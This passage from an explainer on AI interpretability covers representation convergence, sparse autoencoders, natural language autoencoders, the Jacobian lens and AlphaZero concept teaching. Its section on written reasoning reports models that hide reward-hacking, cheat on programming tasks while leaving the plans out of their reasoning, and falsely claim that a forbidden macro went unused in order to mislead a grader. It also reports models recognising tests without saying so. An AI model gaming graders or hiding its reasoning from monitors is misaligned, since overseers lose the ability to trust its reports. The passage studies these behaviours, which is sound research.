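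How local the agreement is depends on the number of pictures. In a collection of a thousand, a car's nearest neighbours may be other vehicles because nothing closer is available. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many pictures, a vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make.

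Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of this fall to the measure, since the ten nearest items out of millions lie much closer than the ten nearest out of a thousand. When the number of neighbours grew with the collection, the score stayed roughly stable. But Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections, so the stricter test can be passed. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text doesn't explain the whole gap either. Vision models and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the contents of those categories differently.

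Researchers disagree about whether neural networks also converge on an overall map. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the items, and finds growing agreement that extends beyond neighbourhoods. Shi and colleagues reply that about 88% of the links that two models share merely join an item to its nearest neighbour. They also question the correction that removed the global trend. For one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85. They attribute this reversal to the step that searches for the best layer. When they fixed the layer in advance, the trend kept its direction after the correction.

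The trend may be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the recent ones agreed with vision models less than the original trend would predict from their reasoning test scores. The trend partly continued on the language tests that Huh and colleagues used.

### Two models can agree on something nobody understands

Even if the strongest form of the Platonic hypothesis were true and all capable networks learned the same representation, people might be unable to understand it. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction for which no adequate human description exists.

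Non-robust features are a real example of patterns that networks share but people don't recognize. Both networks in the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues could use these features, but the pictures just looked mislabelled to people. The success of one retinal network also hasn't made another any easier to interpret.

The comparisons between vision and language models also favour familiar concepts, because the captions were written by people describing what they had noticed. A vision model may track a texture that no caption mentions, but a language model would have no matching representation of it. High agreement would show that both models had learned things people talk about, and low agreement might mean that the vision model had also learned much that people don't describe.

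There is also a philosophical objection to inferring what networks represent from their agreement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) invokes the disjunction problem, which is that correlations alone cannot settle what a representation is about. If a state occurs in response to horses, and also to cows on dark nights, it might stand for "horse" with occasional errors, or for "horse or cow in the dark" with none. Two networks with matching states could share either meaning. The paper suggests that part of the measured alignment may be spurious correlation, and calls for analyzing representations by what a system does with them.

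### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

To find out whether people understand what a network has learned, researchers have to show them individual pieces of it. They usually obtain these pieces with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of possible features, using only a few at a time.

In the tomato network, tomato A had the activation (3, 4), and the direction for ripeness was (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying that direction by 5 gives (3, 4), so an autoencoder with a ripeness feature can rebuild tomato A's activation from that one feature at strength 5. It cannot rebuild tomato B's activation, (4, −3), from the ripeness feature. But if it also has a feature with the direction (0.8, −0.6), it can use that feature at strength 5. We can work back through the weights to find that the strength of this second feature equals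 redness minus twice the softness, so it is high for tomatoes that are red but still hard.

The autoencoder learned the directions because they allowed it to rebuild many activations accurately from few features. Nobody gave it the labels "ripe" or "red but hard". A person then looks at the tomatoes that activate a feature most strongly and tries to say what they have in common. She might recognise the second group as tomatoes that will travel well, or she might not recognise what they share.

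An autoencoder for a real network has many more features than the activation has values. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from about 1.28 million photographs. For most of the models they studied, each autoencoder had 7,680 features, ten times the number of values in the activation, and could use only 38 at once.

### Human tests of vision models

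Colin and colleagues used these features to test whether more capable vision models are easier or harder for people to understand. They compared two supervised models, which were trained on photographs with human labels, and four foundation models, which learn from very large collections without a label for each object and are then used for many purposes. Of the foundation models, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text.

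Earlier studies had shown people examples of what a feature responds to and asked which of two new pictures would also activate it. Colin and colleagues found that people could often guess correctly without understanding the feature. When they replaced the helpful examples with nearly uninformative ones, participants should have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another. In the original study, participants had scored 83% for the first model and 80% for the second, so relative to these baselines, the second model did better.

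Their own tests made it harder to answer by elimination. Each participant saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps showing where it was active in each, and an artificial image designed to activate it as much as possible. In one test, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The team scored the descriptions by how well they fitted the photographs, measured with a model that compares text with images, and by how closely different people's descriptions agreed. The results below come from 377 participants and about 13,400 responses.

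| Model | Training | Location (chance = 50) | Fit of description (chance = 0.19) | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

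All four foundation models did worse on all these measures than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. Yet people were far better than chance at finding where features were active, even in the lowest-scoring model. People also judged their own understanding poorly, giving DINOv2 the highest confidence ratings of the six models even though it had the lowest scores for location and agreement.

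The results do not establish that stronger models are harder to understand. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between legibility and performance at classifying images, dividing them into regions, or picking out individual objects, and they conclude that the two are largely independent. But they tested only six models, and a sample that small could easily miss a real decline in legibility as performance rises. For the first two tasks, every correlation was negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. The study does count against the hope that models become easier to understand simply by becoming more capable.

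Two other properties did correlate with legibility. Features that were active in a small part of the image were easier to understand, which makes sense because people struggle to work out what the highlighted areas of a diffuse feature have in common. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 for location. Models' features were also easier to understand if the models grouped things into the same broad categories as people, for instance by placing a buffalo closer to a spider than to grass. Agreement with people about finer distinctions, such as those between two species of butterfly, made no detectable difference. Koepke and colleagues also found that most of the agreement between pictures and text was in broad categories.

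Colin and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because foundation models succeed partly through "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to an observer. Their experiment cannot distinguish this from the simpler possibility that the features are mixtures of familiar things, or that the autoencoder separated those things poorly.

### Have researchers looked only for familiar concepts?

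Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside models, such as refusal, sentiment and truthfulness. Pierucci and colleagues call this a Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked why nobody had seen aliens in so large a universe. The puzzle here is why networks seem to organise information in familiar ways when they could do so in a vast number of others.

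Their answer is that most methods can find only what a person has already named. To train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from an activation, a researcher needs examples labelled with that property. To find a direction for a personality trait, she starts from a description of the trait. Network Dissection, an early method for vision models, compares each unit with a fixed list of objects, textures and colours. A collection of findings made this way is a biased sample, and the absence of alien concepts from it is weak evidence that models have none. (This objection does not depend on the separate argument by Pierucci and colleagues that there are more possible concepts than finite descriptions.)

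Pierucci and colleagues argue that the objection also applies to sparse autoencoders. These are trained without human labels, but researchers still judge them by whether people can name the results. If an autoencoder produces a thousand features and a paper discusses only the fifty with clear labels, the selection happens after training instead. Natural language autoencoders may select even more strongly for what language can express, because they must put everything into sentences.

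The autoencoder can also introduce errors before anyone labels its output. It represents features as directions, so it may split a concept with another shape, such as the circle of weekdays, across several features. It reconstructs activations only approximately, and no feature represents what it misses. Barez and colleagues list further failures, including features that never become active, duplicates, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. An unlabelled feature might therefore reflect an alien concept in the model or a fault in the autoencoder.

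This makes it hard to say what share of features can't be labelled, because the share depends on what counts as a successful label. If any plausible phrase will do, the share may be tiny, since a language model asked to describe a feature will usually produce one. If the label has to predict exactly when the feature is active, the share is larger, because exceptions such as the missing Paris count as failures. It could be larger still if the label has to describe something the model actually uses. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoder features matched recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on the model's computation.

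Colin and colleagues measured how well people's descriptions fit a feature, not how often people failed. Scores run from 0.13 to 0.35, with chance at 0.19. The typical description scored 0.274 for the best model, about halfway from chance to the top of the range, and about two-fifths of the way for the worst. People usually understood something about a feature without identifying it precisely.

Their way of choosing features also answers part of the sampling objection. They took 559 photographs at random, one from each of 559 broad classes, and tested the three features that mattered most to the model's classification of each, whether or not anyone found those features interesting or could name them. People still located these features well, which is better evidence of overlap than a list of successful labels would be. But the model was classifying photographs into 1,000 categories that people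 had devised, so the features that mattered most were probably biased towards human concepts. The team also left out features that were active across more than a tenth of all image patches, and these may have been among the hardest to describe.

To avoid this bias, Pierucci and colleagues propose first looking for internal structures that recur across many inputs and that change the model's behaviour in a consistent way when researchers alter them. Researchers would try to name the structures only after finding them. The strongest candidates would be structures that stayed stable even though every proposed label failed.

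Biologists already work in a similar way with animal sounds. A network called TweetyBERT learned the notes, syllables and phrases of canary song from unlabeled recordings. For language models, the proposal is still a sketch with hypothetical examples. Until someone carries it out, the sampling objection weakens the evidence that models think in human concepts, but it isn't evidence that they have alien ones.

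## Translating a model's internal states into words

Labeling a feature from a sparse autoencoder still requires someone to look at examples and think of a phrase. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published two methods that translate activations directly into words. Natural language autoencoders produce a few short paragraphs about an activation, and the Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single words. Both methods produce words for any activation, so the hard part is checking whether the words are right.

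### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, rebuild an activation from a written description instead of from a few features. They use two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

- The verbaliser receives an activation in its prompt, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words).
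- The reconstructor reads only the description and turns it back into a list of numbers.

Suppose the verbaliser receives the activation of tomato A, (3, 4), and writes "a ripe tomato". The reconstructor produces (3.5, 3) from this phrase. The squared error is (3 − 3.5)² + (4 − 3)² = 1.25. If the verbaliser instead wrote "very ripe and slightly soft" and the reconstructor produced (3.1, 3.9), the error would fall to 0.02, so training would favour the longer phrase.

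The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the average of this error over many activations:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here, h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and the double bars stand for the distance between them. The reconstructor learns by adjusting its weights to reduce the error on the descriptions it receives. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors. A penalty keeps its writing close to its original style.

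An error of 0.35 might be good or bad, depending on how much the activations vary in the first place. Researchers therefore compare it with V, the error they would get by guessing the average activation every time. The resulting score is the fraction of variance explained:

Score = 1 − L / V

If V is 1.0 and L is 0.35, the score is 1 − 0.35 / 1.0 = 0.65. A guess of the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

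The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score went up. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a warm start. They gave a Claude model text snippets cut off at random points and asked it what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. The warm start typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and training on the rebuilding error raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

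The Claude model that wrote the guesses was given only the text, not the activations. The verbaliser therefore learned its style, and what a description should contain, from another model's guesses.

### Acting on a description to test it

Some of the best evidence for the descriptions comes from experiments in which researchers edited a description and watched what the model did. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits repeatedly, which suggests that the model had picked its rhyme before starting the second line.

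Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they made the change strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

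Adding a "mouse" direction might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Another experiment helps to rule this out. The researchers asked for a random odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference as before. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit had not supplied any number for the model to repeat. (The behaviour is fragile. It changes with small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.)

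A description can also lead to a discovery that other evidence confirms. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the text contained any plausible clue, as if the model were treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language.

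The descriptions can also contain information that is missing from the conversation. Anthropic had trained a version of an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The biases came from an invented research paper in its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder on this model's activations, using only ordinary text. Its descriptions mentioned the biases, and sometimes the invented paper, even when the prompt had nothing to do with them, so the verbaliser cannot have been merely summarising the prompt. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so some of this knowledge may have come from the verbaliser rather than the activations.

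### Confabulation

The descriptions also contain many confabulations, which are fluent but false statements about what an activation holds. For the rabbit couplet, they referred to an introductory line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, they included the name of a chronicle that the text did not mention.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers had another model split the descriptions into claims and check each against the text that Opus 4.6 had been reading. About 64% of claims about the general theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore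 recommend reading for repeated themes and distrusting details.

They could check these claims against the text, but they had no comparable way to check a claim that the model suspects a trick or has planned a rhyme. The accuracy figures therefore apply only to the claims that are easiest to verify, and nobody knows how often the descriptions are right about the model's internal processing.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the reconstruction score kept rising. One might expect training to reduce confabulation, since false claims should make the activation harder to rebuild, and deleting a true claim did hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one.

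### A high score from false descriptions

A later experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights, suggests that the score may depend little on truth. Researchers trained two natural language autoencoders on the model that differed only in the warm start. Claude made its best guesses about each text for one, and was told to write related but false statements for the other.

| | Started from best guesses | Started from false statements |
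|---|---|---|
| Score after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Score after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text. By the end of training, 99.3% of the claims from the version that started with false statements were implausible, yet it rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal version. In the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds while its score for rebuilding activations rose.

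False descriptions can work because the reconstructor only needs them to vary consistently with the activations. If a verbaliser called every ripe tomato "square" and every unripe one "round", a reconstructor that had learned this code could rebuild the activations even though "square" is false. The false statements in the experiment may have followed similar patterns, much as number lists can carry a preference for cats.

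Much of the information may also come from a small part of the description that is usually right. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. A version trained on only the final paragraph of each description, which deals with that word, still scored 0.67.

The training did remove some errors. In another run, the researchers ended every warm-start description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, and the verbaliser dropped the sentence within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping to tell them apart. Systematic falsehoods can help distinguish activations, so training may not remove them.

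The experiment used one small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's own training run on the same model. Even in the normal version, its descriptions were much less accurate than those for Opus 4.6. But the Opus autoencoder had a lower score, 0.61, which also suggests that the score is a poor guide to accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own descriptions by paraphrasing them, reordering them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so a code that depends on the exact wording is unlikely. These tests wouldn't reveal a code like the square tomatoes, because "square" keeps its meaning in a paraphrase or in French.

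A good score therefore shows that the description carries information about the activation in a form the reconstructor can use, but not that the words have their ordinary meaning. Researchers have to test the description's claims separately, as in the cases of the reward and the Russian replies, to find out whether a person can use it in the same way.

A low score also doesn't show that the rest of the activation is impossible to put into words. A score of 0.65 leaves 35% of the variance unexplained, but that 35% isn't a measure of the size of M minus H. The score rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so descriptions from later in training include some of what earlier ones missed. The length limit may keep out details that a longer description could include, and the reconstructor may fail to make use of a good description. Variance also measures how much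 the numbers in the activation change, which need not match how much they matter to the model's behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to state the trigger, although researchers can detect it by other means. A person who found the trigger might still be able to describe it.

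### The Jacobian lens

A verbaliser is itself a large network, and it can add things that the activation does not contain. The Jacobian lens is much simpler. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses it to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, immediately or later.

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each producing a new activation. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a fixed table of numbers, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The lens estimates how an activation in an earlier layer will affect these scores.

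To do this, the researchers work out how much each number in the final activation would change if they nudged one number in the earlier activation. Suppose a nudge of 0.1 changes a final number by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The rates of change are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. A table of all such rates is a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 texts, and over the current and later positions in each, to get a single table J for each layer:

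J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Word scores = W × norm(J × h)

"Norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before it selects a word. An activation may lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text, so averaging across texts isolates its general tendency to make the model produce the word.

The highest-scoring words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in its middle layers. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the highest-scoring words included "ERROR".

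The lens gives every token a direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that one can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Any activation splits into a J-space part, the closest match that a few of these directions can produce, and a remainder. The J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

### Swapping one word for another

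To test whether the model uses these words, the researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", then swapped the two values and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered "6". In 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, swapping the hidden word produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

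A single swap can change several kinds of answer. When the researchers swapped "China" in for "France", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Across a wider set of such questions, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model's representation of a small number doesn't line up with the direction for the number's name.

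The J-space part also has far more influence than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues found directions for concepts without the lens, split each into its J-space part and the rest, and swapped the parts separately. In one test, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. In another, it had to answer questions with an unspoken step, like the one about the spider.

| What the researchers swapped | Model was likely to name the new concept | Answer matched the new concept |
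|---|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, the J-space part made up only 6 to 7% of the concept's variance. The last row suggests that the rest acted mostly by changing the J-space in later layers. Over 90% of the variance had almost no direct influence on what the model reported, which illustrates why unexplained variance is a poor measure of what a translation misses.

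### What fails without the J-space

The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, across a range of middle layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to write, so that the test would affect its internal steps more than its output. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and it classified the sentiment of texts, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that required an unspoken step fell to near zero in the heaviest version of the test, and it became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets.

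In one test, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model must also have represented the language outside the J-space, in a form that it used for writing but not for answering questions.

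The model can also move information into the J-space when a task requires it. To break lines at the right width, it has to track how many characters each line contains, but the lens showed no numbers while it did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the model's answer.

The lens is biased towards human concepts because it can only name things for which the model has a token. "Prompt injection", an attack in which someone hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues also found lists they could not interpret. These might be noise, concepts without a one-word name, or meaningful content that the researchers failed to recognise. Researchers could mistake a machine-only concept for a fault in the method,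 as with unlabelled autoencoder features.

### Comparison with conscious access in people

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea for these experiments from global workspace theory. According to the theory, many specialised systems in the brain work without our awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace they all share. A person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

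Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, to respond. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They see close parallels with the theory in how the J-space supports reports, holds a limited amount of information, feeds many different computations and plays little part in routine ones. They were especially struck that it emerged during training without anyone designing it.

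Dehaene and Naccache also list important differences. Information enters the human workspace suddenly, in an all-or-nothing way they call ignition, and in their first draft they objected that nobody had shown this in Claude. The Anthropic team then gave the model blends of two country names. Early layers represented the blend in proportion, while later layers represented one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache consider this evidence for ignition but say it "remains to be fully demonstrated".

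The J-space's capacity also looked too large, at about 25 active words compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. Further tests showed that many of these words belong to a single idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any one layer.

Another difference is that the brain's workspace depends on signals that keep circulating, whereas a language model passes information through its layers once for each token. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has a sense of a continuous self. They don't think these differences rule out some form of machine consciousness, but they urge caution in drawing parallels with the human mind.

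Dehaene and Naccache's remarks on introspection matter more for anyone hoping to understand a model by asking it questions. People can report fairly well on slow, step-by-step thinking, but they often invent explanations for their other mental processes without realising it. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the same is true of Claude, citing earlier work by Anthropic in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

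The evidence for the J-space does not depend on the comparison with consciousness. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he concludes that the method is finding "something significant" whether or not it resembles a global workspace. But a forum post, *J-Lens*, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have a comparable workspace.

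### Hard to report is not the same as untranslatable

Over 90% of the variance in Claude's activations lies outside the J-space, and the model has trouble reporting what is there. People may still be able to understand it, just as someone who measures a cyclist's movements can explain how she keeps her balance even if she can't.

Researchers have already translated some of what lies outside the J-space. They found the character count that the model uses to break lines, which isn't in the J-space unless someone asks for it. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space mostly concerned syntax and low-level bookkeeping. People already understand grammar, even if a model cannot report on its own use of it.

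In an informal test, Viswanath inserted known concepts into a model's activations, some inside the J-space and some outside it. The model named only those inside, while a natural language autoencoder named both and produced no false positives in the control conditions. Because Viswanath had chosen the concepts, the autoencoder's descriptions could be checked against a right answer, which is usually missing for ordinary activations. But the concepts were familiar and artificially inserted, so the test does not show that the autoencoder can translate whatever a model normally represents outside the J-space.

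### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This "chain of thought" is already in words, so it seems to need no translation. The model can also use it to work out the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions from Sonnet 4.5, the model did much better on school mathematics problems if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer directly. They suggest that the written steps held intermediate results that would otherwise have to stay in the J-space.

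A model's writing still shows only part of what it computes. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints into test questions and found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it. Rewarding correct answers during training at first made the models more likely to mention the hints they used, but the improvement soon levelled off.

Training can also make written reasoning a worse guide to what a model will do. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a second model could often catch a reasoning model cheating on programming tasks by reading the written reasoning, which tended to include plans to cheat. When the researchers penalised the reasoning model for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out but often kept cheating.

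With Anthropic's newer methods, researchers can look for what a model leaves out of its text. During training, Claude Mythos Preview, a more recent model, was told not to use macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code) in a programming task. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The model did not explain why in its written output, but according to the natural language autoencoder, its activations represented a grader that the line was meant to mislead.

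Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched more systematically for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. They sampled 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of any of them mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate in real programming sessions was 4%, which came from two sessions that were both about designing tests.

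The descriptions could be confabulated here too, so the researchers checked whether the rate fell when they rewrote the test questions to look more realistic. It fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations they tried. The rates are still only useful for comparison, because a rate of 20% does not mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time. The method also misses some signs of suspicion. In a scenario designed to tempt the model into blackmail, these signs appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's written reasoning, apparently because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant passage.

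Training on written text can also change a model's internal processing. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 on what it should write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its conduct, then tested it on tasks without interruptions. On a scale from 0 (full admission) to 1 (outright deception), its average score for reporting invented software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" had become more active in its J-space, and removing the corresponding directions raised the score to 0.22. The training in OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, mainly changed the model's words.

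Written reasoning may therefore become less readable, especially if developers penalise models for what they write in it.

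## Teaching people concepts that a machine has found

Chess coaches often teach an idea without fully describing it. They give a student several puzzles on the same theme, and she picks up the idea by solving them. In the same way, people might learn a concept that a machine has found, even if nobody can put it into words.

Schut and colleagues tried to teach four grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any person, and first reported their results in 2023. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes the aim as finding concepts that the machine has and humans lack (M minus H) and adding them to human knowledge (H).

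AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations. This overlap may shrink deeper inside a network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". Familiar concepts are harder to find in those deeper layers, but people might still be able to understand whatever has replaced them.

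### Finding a concept without a label

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in its activations, like the ripeness arrow in the tomato network. They had no labelled examples of the concepts to help them find these directions, so they used AlphaZero's own choices between moves.

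Before it moves, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search settles on one line of play as the best. Suppose AlphaZero picks this line because it makes White's pieces more active. The activations along the best line should then lie further in the "active pieces" direction than the activations along a worse line. The researchers wrote this as a condition:

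v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

v is the concept vector the researchers are looking for, z⁺ is the activation at one step of the best line, and z⁻ is the activation at the same step of a worse line. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, as in the ripeness score. AlphaZero may also choose a line because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece. For these cases, the researchers reverse the inequality.

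Many vectors can meet the conditions, so the researchers choose the one with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of its numbers with any minus signs ignored. This sparsity penalty pushes most of the numbers to zero.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Along the best line it is (5, 3) and then (6, 1), and along a worse line it is (3, 2) and then (4, 2). The vector (1, 0.5) meets the condition at both steps, because it gives the best line scores of 6.5 and 6.5 and the worse line scores of 4 and 5. The vector (0.5, 0) also meets it, with scores of 2.5 and 3 against 1.5 and 2, and its L1 norm is 0.5 instead of 1.5. If the best line has to lead by at least 1 at each step, no vector with a smaller L1 norm works. (Without a minimum lead, a vector of zeros would meet every condition.) The penalty has led to a weight of zero for the second number, which was higher in the best line at the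 first step and lower at the second.

Real activations are much longer, with 16,384 numbers in one of the layers the team searched. The search is still practical because it is a convex optimisation problem, where a solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall. This means the computer can't get stuck on a poor answer. The team also compared the best line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves, which made a vector less likely to capture noise or a mixture of ideas.

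To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In the layer that chooses moves, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. Two layers in between showed almost no difference, so they left them out.

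### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The method produces many vectors, and many of them represent things that people already know or that apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% of the points in a match between them. The ideas that separate the two are ones that AlphaZero learned late in its training.

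They then tested whether an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero, the student, could learn each concept. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are new positions where the vector meets the conditions. The student chose the same best move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

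A weaker player should improve after any lessons from a stronger one, so the researchers trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much less than the first. For the concepts whose results the researchers show, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes improved the first student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training would have.

Finally, they checked each concept for novelty by trying to rebuild its vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they used.

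The teachability step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty step removed 27.1% of those that remained, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both. The other 983 are not necessarily unteachable. According to the paper, the 97.6% figure is due to the search for a student that did not yet know the concept, so many of the rejected candidates may have been too easy.

The novelty score is also limited because it doesn't directly measure what grandmasters know. It compares two sets of games after AlphaZero's network has processed both. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to play it.

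### The test with four grandmasters

The four participants had all won world championship titles. Each of them studied three or four concepts, with a different set for each player, in three phases:

- In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept, which gave a baseline.
- In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines of play that AlphaZero had calculated.
- In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

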